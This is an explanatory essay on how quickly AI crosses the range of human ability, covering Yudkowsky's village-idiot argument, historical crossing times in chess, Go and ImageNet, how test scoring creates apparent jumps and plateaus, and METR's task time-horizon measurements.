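The idea that the human range is narrow comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who described two scales of intelligence in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life people compete and cooperate only with other people, so their scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky's own scale puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, and extends far to the right for minds far beyond any human. He argued that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain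 parts and perhaps a few minor genetic differences, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was the genius. The philosopher Nick Bostrom repeated the point in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" from a less human-centered perspective.

Many people don't see the human range as narrow. When Yudkowsky showed his scale at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Shulman had noticed that some academics seemed to space the mouse, the chimpanzee, the average human and Einstein out evenly.

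Readers have drawn a timetable for AI from Yudkowsky's essay, although it doesn't contain one. The blogger Scott Alexander spelled out the inference in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, a forecaster might expect it to reach the level of an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. But if Yudkowsky's scale is right, AI could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

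Even with less extreme numbers, most of the rise in ratings would come near the end. Suppose it takes 95 years of steady work to build an AI as capable as the village idiot, and five more to match Einstein. People who think of the village idiot as 20% of the way to Einstein will raise the AI's rating by 20 points in the first 95 years and by 80 points in the last five. The rating rises about 76 times as fast in those last five years, even though the work continues at the same pace.

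AI will seem to leap across the human range only if people see that range as most of the scale, and Hofstadter's reaction suggests that many do. AI also has to cross the range in a small share of the total time, and critics dispute that it will.

### Similar brains, different abilities

A reader at Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If having the same brain parts were enough to make two minds close, a mouse's mind would be very close to Einstein's.

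Grace raised a deeper problem in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), using the example of a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look nearly identical, but some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. An inventor whose home-made car is slower than all of them might reason that, since the cars are so alike, hers will soon be very fast once it reaches two miles per hour. But a rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast one, and a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon. The inventor still has to do that design work, which might take two centuries.

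A person of low ability may have a brain with the same design as Einstein's but more faults, whereas an AI of similar ability may lack that design altogether. Grace adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one. AI became more capable than a dead person years ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living people.

Harmful mutations could explain the faults. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them, so the spread of ability in a population settles where the two processes balance. People would then differ in ability whether better brains were easy or hard to design. Grace acknowledges that the spread would be more informative if the damage from a single mutation were closely related to how hard it is to design a slightly better brain.

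All this weakens the inference from similar brains, but it doesn't show that the human range is wide. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, cites differences in performance as evidence that it is. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these researchers and students were probably above average, so the gap between the best and an ordinary person should be even larger.

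AI Impacts cautions that it isn't clear how much of these gaps comes from general ability and how much from learning or non-cognitive skills. A tenfold difference in output also needn't mean a tenfold difference in how hard the two minds would be to build. The history of AI is more direct evidence, since it shows how long machines took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top.

### How long the crossing took

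AI Impacts estimated this for several tasks. The last column of the table shows the years spent in the human range divided by the total time from the first known attempt to top human level.

| Task | Years from first attempt to beginner level | Years from beginner to top human level | Share of the total spent in the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 | About 49 | Nearly all |
| English draughts | About 4 | About 38 | About 90% |
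| Go | Under 19 | Over 30 | Over 60% |
| StarCraft | About 0 | About 21 | Nearly all |
| ImageNet image classification | Over 14 | 3 | Under 18% |

The definitions of "beginner" and "top" vary from task to task, and some are much firmer than others. Chess has a common measure in the Elo system, which rates players by their results against each other and puts a beginner at about 800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of AI's crossing from beginner to top level to 1957, when a program apparently played at beginner level, although the figure comes from a graph with no stated source. The crossing ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person had been rated as of 2020. The computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion Garry Kasparov is more famous, but winning one match doesn't prove that a player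 is stronger overall. The crossing took forty years even if 1997 is used as the end point.

According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 at the latest. It took until 2017 for one to beat the top-ranked player, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie. A new version released that October won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke. The last stretch was abrupt. Alexander recalls that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. This would have looked like a leap to someone who followed only professional matches, but anyone watching programs slowly improve against amateurs would have seen three decades of progress with a jump at the end.

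The evidence for draughts is patchier. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, AI Impacts dates beginner level to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a program on television. Part of the evidence that it played decently is that IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points after shareholders saw it. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. This puts Chinook close to the level of the best human player, but not clearly above it.

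StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, concludes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft-playing programs that a program could have beaten a novice from the game's release in 1998. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who came about 13th in that year's championship circuit. By late 2019 it could defeat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). Some people were still better than AlphaStar, so crossing the full human range takes more than 21 years.

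ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. Few people have tried to classify them competitively, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses improvised human benchmarks. For the untrained benchmark, the researchers and a few friends, five people in all, tried to name what was in each picture within five guesses, and their median error rate was 19%. The trained benchmark is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. A neural network passed the untrained benchmark in 2012 with 15.3% errors, and another passed the trained one in 2015 with 4.5%.

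This crossing took less than five years even if the standard for beginners is lowered to 74%, the score of the worst of the five people. The best entry in the 2010 ImageNet contest scored just under 72%. The standard for experts is weaker, because two annotators who practised on a few hundred pictures are hardly comparable to a chess champion.

In the games, machines spent most of their history within the human range. Measured against Kasparov, chess programs improved for four decades, with no long wait before they entered that range and no sudden jump at the end. Image classification fits the village-idiot argument much better, because classifiers spent many years below the level of any ordinary person and then crossed the human range quickly.

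### Why games might mislead

Most of the evidence on how long AI takes to cross the human range comes from games. Of the five crossing times listed in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, four are for games and the other is for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Grace added backgammon, which took about two decades, in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She thought machine translation and driving were also moving gradually through the human range, but acknowledged that the games are similar enough that they could all be exceptions.

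Human skill at these games also reflects years of training. A chess beginner usually has a normal brain and almost no practice, so the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster reflects thousands of hours of study as well as a difference in talent. A reader of Grace's post compared this to further training a general text model on British history. The model would get much better at history questions, but the improvement wouldn't show how much general ability can vary. People may even choose chess as a competitive game because practice makes such a difference. If training accounts for most of the human range in chess, 49 years is a poor guide to how long AI needs to go from ordinary to exceptional general intelligence.

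Grace also considered whether minds like ours might scale better than chess programs. Each doubling of hardware added 30–60 Elo points to a chess program. She estimated very roughly, from the correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. At those rates, climbing from a beginner's 800 to the human record of 2882 would take a chess program 35 to 69 doublings of hardware, but would take something that scaled like a brain only about seven. The estimate for brains extrapolates a modest correlation far beyond any brain that exists, so it shows at most that general AI could cross the range much faster than chess programs did.

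Alexander had found the village-idiot argument convincing until he saw the crossing times, and in his essay he tries several ways to reconcile the two. He starts with Grace's explanation based on mutations. He accepts that it could account for differences between people, but he remains puzzled because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

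Alexander suggests that perhaps most people can't use their brains' full power for chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things out of blocks. She can build a working calculator from the blocks, but it will manage only a couple of operations per second, however fast the computer is. A brain that evolved for other purposes might play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and strong players might be people who have found a more direct one. That would explain why beginners are barely better than the worst possible player. The explanation works less well for driving, which relies on seeing objects and coordinating movement, as brains evolved to do. In 2017 he had the impression that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

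Machines might also be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others. A self-driving car reacts faster than any person but may cope badly with ice or with animals on the road, so its average falls somewhere in the human range. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the average fell there so often. One of his readers gave a good explanation, which was that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance. Nobody holds a contest in compiling spreadsheets, for example, so tasks where machines are far ahead or far behind are left out of the comparison.

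His boldest proposal is that the human range really is vast. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gained points at a constant rate would spend three quarters of its time between the village idiot and Einstein, so we wouldn't expect its ratings to shoot up at the end.

Brain measurements don't settle how narrow the human range is. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a gap nearly as large as the one between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. Alexander also looked at brain size adjusted for body size, which gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if you subtract the scores (5 points against 2), but smaller if you divide them (threefold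 against fivefold). Nobody knows which comparison better reflects the effort of building an AI.

Even if the human range is vast, AI could still cross it quickly. Evolution got from apes to humans quickly, so if the gap between them is enormous, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. He notes that AI progress hasn't followed this pattern so far.

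### Yudkowsky's revision

By 2025, language models had been giving answers that seemed to fall between the village idiot's and Einstein's for several years. When someone on social media called the "tiny gap" chart completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. But he noted that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1. He had also won a bet against peers who expected slower progress.

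Some readers thought Yudkowsky had conceded too much, since they took the essay to be about the vast space above human intelligence. He replied that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently a village idiot to apparently Einstein. Other readers thought he should have conceded more, because in his 2008 debate with Hanson he had predicted that AI capability would rise rapidly at some point, and had defined "rapid" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

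How narrow the human range looks, if AI takes five years to cross it, depends on how progress is measured. If the compute used for AI only doubled every year, the latest five years would account for about 97% of all the compute ever used for AI, so the human range would take up most of the total inputs. It would take up only five of seventy-five doublings, or about 7%, which is also its share of the years. But ratings rise or fall over calendar time, so a five-year crossing after seventy years of work could still put most of their change near the end, though it wouldn't feel sudden.

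Yudkowsky's defenders also attributed the slow crossing of the human range to the way developers train language models. A model that learns to imitate human text can quickly reach roughly the level of the people who wrote it, because the internet has an enormous amount of ordinary writing. It has far less writing by geniuses, so progress beyond that level has to come from slower, more laborious methods. On this account, an AI that learned some other way might still leap from ordinary to exceptional.

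If imitation were the main reason, progress should have slowed near human level. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete half the time, had kept growing smoothly, if anything slightly faster than before. The defender replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a single training run takes a model from random output to near-human ability within months, whereas each later advance needs new ideas from researchers. They can both be right, since the defender was describing a single training run and the critic was describing successive models. People who rate the field's progress mostly see successive models, so the smooth trend is more relevant to them.

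Another suggestion is that models make up for mediocre intelligence with huge amounts of knowledge. If so, they are crossing the human range of performance slowly by learning more, and Yudkowsky could still be right that the difference between an ordinary brain and a brilliant one is small. But this would not support the forecast that AI performance will leap from one level to the other.

### Faster crossings since 2023

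On some intellectual tasks, AI has recently crossed the human range quickly, much more as it did on ImageNet than in chess. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on science questions that require careful reasoning. Late that year, researchers released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that experts with PhD-level training scored 65% on it, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves, while the best model scored 39%. About a year later, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%.

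At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, two DeepMind systems scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language for them, and the systems needed days of computing. In 2025 another DeepMind system scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants. The problems were new, so the systems couldn't have memorised the answers.

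Margondai and colleagues conclude that AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or beyond in one to two years. This is a narrower range than the one AI Impacts timed, which runs from beginners to the best people. A fairer comparison with chess would be the rise from an average player, rated 1500, to a professional, rated 2200. Chess programs took about forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800, and at that average pace those 700 points would have taken about nineteen years. The recent crossings are still roughly ten times as fast.

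They also deserve some scepticism. Developers reported many of the results themselves. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, models given a description of a problem found the faulty files far more often in the test's projects than in others, which suggests that they had memorised some of the test material. GPQA seems more reliable, since an independent audit found most questions in its hardest subset valid. But its record begins in late 2023, when researchers wrote its questions to challenge the models of the time, so it can't show how long AI had already spent below that level.

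Even if AI crosses the human range quickly on individual tests, ratings of the whole field might not jump. Grace argued in 2015 that if AI passed through the human range at different times for different skills, general performance would still change gradually. AI crossed the range on science questions and olympiad problems within about a year of each other, which favours a jump, but its physical skills are far behind. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. A roboticist and a mathematician who each rated their own field in 2026 could therefore reasonably give very different answers.

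## How do test scores turn steady improvement into jumps and plateaus?

The tests may account for part of the speed with which AI recently crossed the human range. Test scores have a minimum and a maximum, and when a system improves at a constant pace, its score usually rises between them at an uneven pace.

A standard model from exam design gives each system a number for its ability and each question a number for its difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is then

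1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. The table shows a system whose ability rises in steps of two units.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | – |
| −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 4 | 98% | 10 points |

If each step takes a year, someone who follows only the score will think that progress took off in the second year and stalled in the fourth, even though ability grew at the same pace throughout.

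The model belongs to item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people. Jo and Wilson (2026) note in *Position* that AI researchers increasingly borrow the theory, and that a fuller version of the model accounts for how sharply each question separates strong systems from weak ones. They also warn that the model treats mistakes as random, whereas an AI system may fail consistently because of a question's wording.

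Real benchmarks mix questions of different difficulty, which flattens the curve. If the difficulties are spread evenly from 10 units below to 10 units above a middle value, each two-unit step near the middle adds 10 points instead of 38, and the score climbs in almost a straight line. Scores jump most on a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard.

### Tasks where everything has to go right

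Many useful tasks consist of a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves this formula for the longest task that a system completes half the time, which is ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. The table applies both formulas as the error rate per step falls tenfold from each row to the next.

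| Reliability per step | Success on 50 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0% | 7 |
| 99% | 60% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% | 6,931 |

On a test of single steps, this system gains 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, and seems to have stopped improving. On 50-step tasks its score jumps early, and on 1,000-step tasks it seems useless until its per-step reliability passes 99%. Yet the length of task it can handle grows tenfold with each gain. The title of Sinha and colleagues' paper refers to this illusion, in which small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long ones.

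The formulas assume that every step is equally reliable and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving language models a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% reliability per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns. The models made more mistakes once the conversation contained some of their own. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. The real curve for long tasks could therefore rise later than the table suggests, or earlier if the system notices and repairs its mistakes.

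A task can also require several abilities at once. A commenter on an online forum used such tasks to argue that AI will look poor until just before it becomes superhuman. The commenter invented a scale of general intelligence that puts a dog at 19, a human at 20 and an unequivocally superhuman AI at 21, and thought AI had perhaps climbed from 2 or 3 in the 1980s to between 10 and 15. On many of the tasks that interest people, a system scores near zero if it falls short of human level in even one required ability. People would therefore still laugh at an AI at 19, even though it already surpassed them in many respects and was close to surpassing them in the rest.

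Jo and Wilson describe a formal version of this idea, in which a system can solve a problem only if it has mastered every skill the problem needs, apart from lucky guesses and careless slips. Suppose a task needs five abilities that improve together, and the chance that each is good enough follows the logistic curve. When that chance is 50% for each ability, the system succeeds 3% of the time. After each ability improves by two units, the system succeeds 53% of the time, and after two more units, 91%. The score rises later than it would if the task needed only one ability, but its steepest rise is only about a third steeper.

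Uneven abilities make a much bigger difference. If four of the five abilities are nearly perfect and the fifth is four units short, the system succeeds about 2% of the time. Its progress on the four strong abilities hardly shows in the score until the weak one catches up, and then it appears all at once.

Some recent benchmarks work this way. FrontierCode 2.0 consists of 132 programming tasks from real open-source projects. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), the project's maintainers judge whether they would accept the AI's changes, and changes that fail even one essential check score zero. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of November 2026, scored 49.1%, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. It would presumably have scored much higher if the test had given marks for each check passed.

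The commenter's conclusion is still too strong. People also notice partial success, and they often make up for what the AI can't do, as when a programmer fixes the one faulty part of a program an AI wrote. Language models impressed many people well before they could complete long projects alone.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that large language models had "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked and which appeared suddenly at sizes nobody had predicted. The next year Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

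They explain this with the same multi-step arithmetic. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a five-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. As the chance of getting each digit right rises from 40% to 60%, 80% and then 95%, the chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 1% to 8%, 33% and then 77%. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly will more often than not score zero on fifty questions and seem to lack the ability altogether.

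Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The models' multiplication and addition scores jumped with size when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead. With more test questions, the researchers could detect that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. When the researchers rescored a family of Google models with the Brier score, which depends on how much probability a model gives the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

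*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a mix of easy and hard questions can have a similar effect. If scores on the hard questions fall as scores on the easy ones rise, the average stays flat until both rise, and then it seems to jump.

Later experiments found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two broad multiple-choice exams over the course of training. Performance began to improve only after the models' loss (their average error in predicting text) fell below a certain threshold, whether it was measured by accuracy, by the probability given to the right answer or by the Brier score.

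Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance plays a part in these jumps. They trained small models to add numbers, starting from hundreds of random starting points, and tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add long numbers and one that had not, and the groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so a chart can jump at any size where that model happens to succeed.

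*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five sizes of a language model called Pythia, with ten training runs for each size. In a typical run, the probability of the right next token stayed tiny, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. The researchers then took some of the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on, from just after a jump and put them into the copy from just before it. This restored most of the new ability, so the jump reflected a real change in the model. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards.

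The dispute has narrowed but is not settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal workings.

Jumps in single skills needn't make the whole field jump if they come at different times, as Grace argued about the human range. Zhao and colleagues' average across runs likewise rose more smoothly than the most common result. The scoring rule probably matters more. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from an answer with four of its five digits right. For that person, the jump in exact scores is real, even if the skill behind it grew steadily. People who rate progress by what AI can do for them will see more jumps than people who rate it by how close its wrong answers were to being right.

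### Why high scores seem to stall

The flat top of the curve can mislead people as much as the steep middle. A blogger who reviewed deep learning results up to 2016 concluded that progress in image recognition was slowing, then added a correction noting that gains in accuracy must shrink as scores approach 100%. The logarithm of the error rate had fallen roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sharp drop when deep learning arrived in 2012.

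Progress on ImageNet from 2010 to 2015 slowed when measured in percentage points of accuracy, but sped up when measured by the share of remaining mistakes eliminated each year. The best entry got about 28% of the pictures wrong in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 3.6% in 2015. Accuracy rose by more than 6 points a year in the first two years and by less than 4 points a year in the next three. Over the same two periods, the error rate fell by about 26% a year and then by about 38% a year.

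The logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), makes a similar correction at both ends of the scale. For a single question in the logistic model, the log odds equal ability minus difficulty, so equal gains in ability produce equal gains in log odds. Going from 50% to 88% adds about two units, as does going from 88% to 98%.

A slowdown doesn't always disappear on a logarithmic scale. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to about 0.4% in five years, then took another fifteen to reach 0.21%. That is a slowdown by any of these measures. Some of the remaining digits may be illegible or mislabelled, in which case greater ability couldn't bring the error to zero. Using log odds to show that ability grew steadily is also somewhat circular, because the logistic model defines a unit of ability by its effect on the odds. Converting scores to log odds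 shows that shrinking gains in points are poor evidence of a slowdown, but it doesn't show that the underlying pace was constant.

### Saturation and replacement

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 language benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the margin of error. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference either, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

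The figure of 29 is less reliable than it looks. Akhtar and colleagues replaced each benchmark's number of questions with its square root so that very large tests would not dominate. A test of 2,500 questions counts as one of 50, which makes its margin of error about seven times as wide. When they used the full number instead, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band. Their index can also be high when the leading models are all stuck at a similar low score, which they call stagnation.

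Once a benchmark saturates, researchers usually write a harder one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such replacement in January 2025. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created the test, which has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best model scored 8.3% at launch, and that the test's makers thought a score above 50% was plausible by the end of that year.

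| Date | Model | Score | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1 | 8.3% | −2.4 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | −0.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53.3% | 0.1 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 74.2% | 1.1 |

The June figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and the November figure comes from Anthropic. The score rose by about three points a month both before and after February 2026. In log odds, it rose by 0.18 a month before February and 0.12 a month after, which looks like a slowdown.

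Neither comparison is very reliable. The test's makers had rejected every question that the models of the time answered correctly, so those models were bound to start near zero. A new model with different gaps in its knowledge would have scored higher even if it was no more capable overall, which probably inflates the early rise. Tool use inflates the last rise.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are now nearing its ceiling, since human experts score about 90% in their fields. Its makers have issued a refined version, HLE-Diamond, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) acknowledges that even a very high score would show expert performance only on closed questions, not an ability to do research independently.

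Replacing old tests with harder ones makes headline scores fall even while models improve. The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. When it replaced three of them with harder ones in January 2026, the top score dropped from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. It climbed to 64.9 by June, but was 58 after another overhaul in October. That overhaul also widened the measured gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, from 3 points to 12, IT之家 reports. Capability indices are meant to avoid these resets by placing models from different years on one scale.

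In July 2026, Claude Opus 5's scores on three versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems, fell on different parts of the curve. It scored 97.5% on the first version, 90.4% on the second and 30.2% on the third, where the previous record was 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. If these scores follow the logistic model, the improvement that added 22 points on the third version would have added only 2 to a score of 97.5%. The gain may also be partly specific to the test. Opus 5 improved much less over an earlier Claude model on a private set of puzzle games, perhaps because its developers could train for the third version's format once that version was public.

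### The last tasks

Superhuman performance across the board covers a vast number of tasks, so the path towards it depends on how their difficulties are distributed. The table shows three invented distributions. In each case, ability grows by the same amount every year and AI has mastered half of all tasks after ten years.

| Distribution of difficulty | Years to 50% of tasks | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
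|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks near the hard end | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Evenly spread | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Long tail of hard tasks | 10 | 33 | 66 |

If most tasks are near the hard end, AI masters half of them in the last three years or so, as the forum commenter would expect. The row assumes the share mastered grows with the cube of the time elapsed. If there is a long tail, AI masters half of the remaining tasks every ten years, and progress in percentage points keeps slowing. Progress also slows in the second half of Hanson's bell curve of job requirements. Nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks with their difficulties, and the answer would depend on how finely the list divided them, for example whether it counted ten kinds of legal work as one task or ten.

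When AI becomes superhuman across the board depends on the tasks it is slowest to master, not on the average task. Suppose there are twenty areas of work, and AI has a 90% chance of surpassing people in each by some year. If the areas are independent, the chance of AI surpassing people in all twenty by then is only 12%. The slowest tasks matter a little less if AI only has to surpass people at "virtually every" task, because it can fall short at a few.

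Abilities aren't independent, however. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 language models to six benchmarks. The statistical model that best predicted answers held back from the analysis combined one general ability with a separate factor for each benchmark. The general ability rose reliably with model size, which makes it more likely that AI will master many tasks at around the same time. But larger models sometimes did better on one benchmark and worse on another. The benchmarks were all written tests, so the study probably understates how uneven AI is across everything people do.

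The best models of late 2026 had different strengths. No model led on all nine tests in the October version of the Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three, including FrontierCode 2.0, while GPT-6 Astra led on a test of scientific work and on the hardest physics problems.

Models also still failed some easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single try. When they had to get all four questions in a related group right, their average fell to 85.8%. The multi-step formula predicts most of that drop, since a system that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions right 89% of the time.

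Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. If the remaining mistakes have many separate causes that developers must fix one by one, an average rating will rise slowly over its last few points. But if better vision would fix most of them, AI could pass human level at about the same time on every task where unreliable vision is the only remaining obstacle.

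## Is measured AI capability itself improving faster?

People who feel that AI is speeding up may be right. Scores on a single benchmark can't settle the question because they have a maximum, so researchers have built measures that don't. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index.

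### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

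ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, α reflects how good the system is at very short tasks, and β is how fast its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, which is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose that each doubling of task length halves a system's odds of success, and that its 50% horizon is two hours. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which the system has on tasks a quarter as long, so its 80% horizon is thirty minutes. Its 99% horizon is 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

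A system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The professionals are also new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knows the project would often finish sooner. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed too few people, drew them from too narrow a circle, and used unrealistic tasks. A computer can score every task, few penalise mistakes, and none involve working with anyone else. METR acknowledges that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

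### From seven months to under four

METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had reached around 50 minutes. METR has changed the task set twice since then.

| Task set | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170, most taking people 8 hours or less | 7 months since 2019 |
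| Early 2026 | 228, with more long ones and some flawed ones removed | About 3.5 months since 2024 |
| November 2026 | Adds much longer and more open-ended ones | About 3.6 months |

Each change came because models were outgrowing the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives this reason for the first change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on that change, estimated that horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks in the newest set that have checkable answers.

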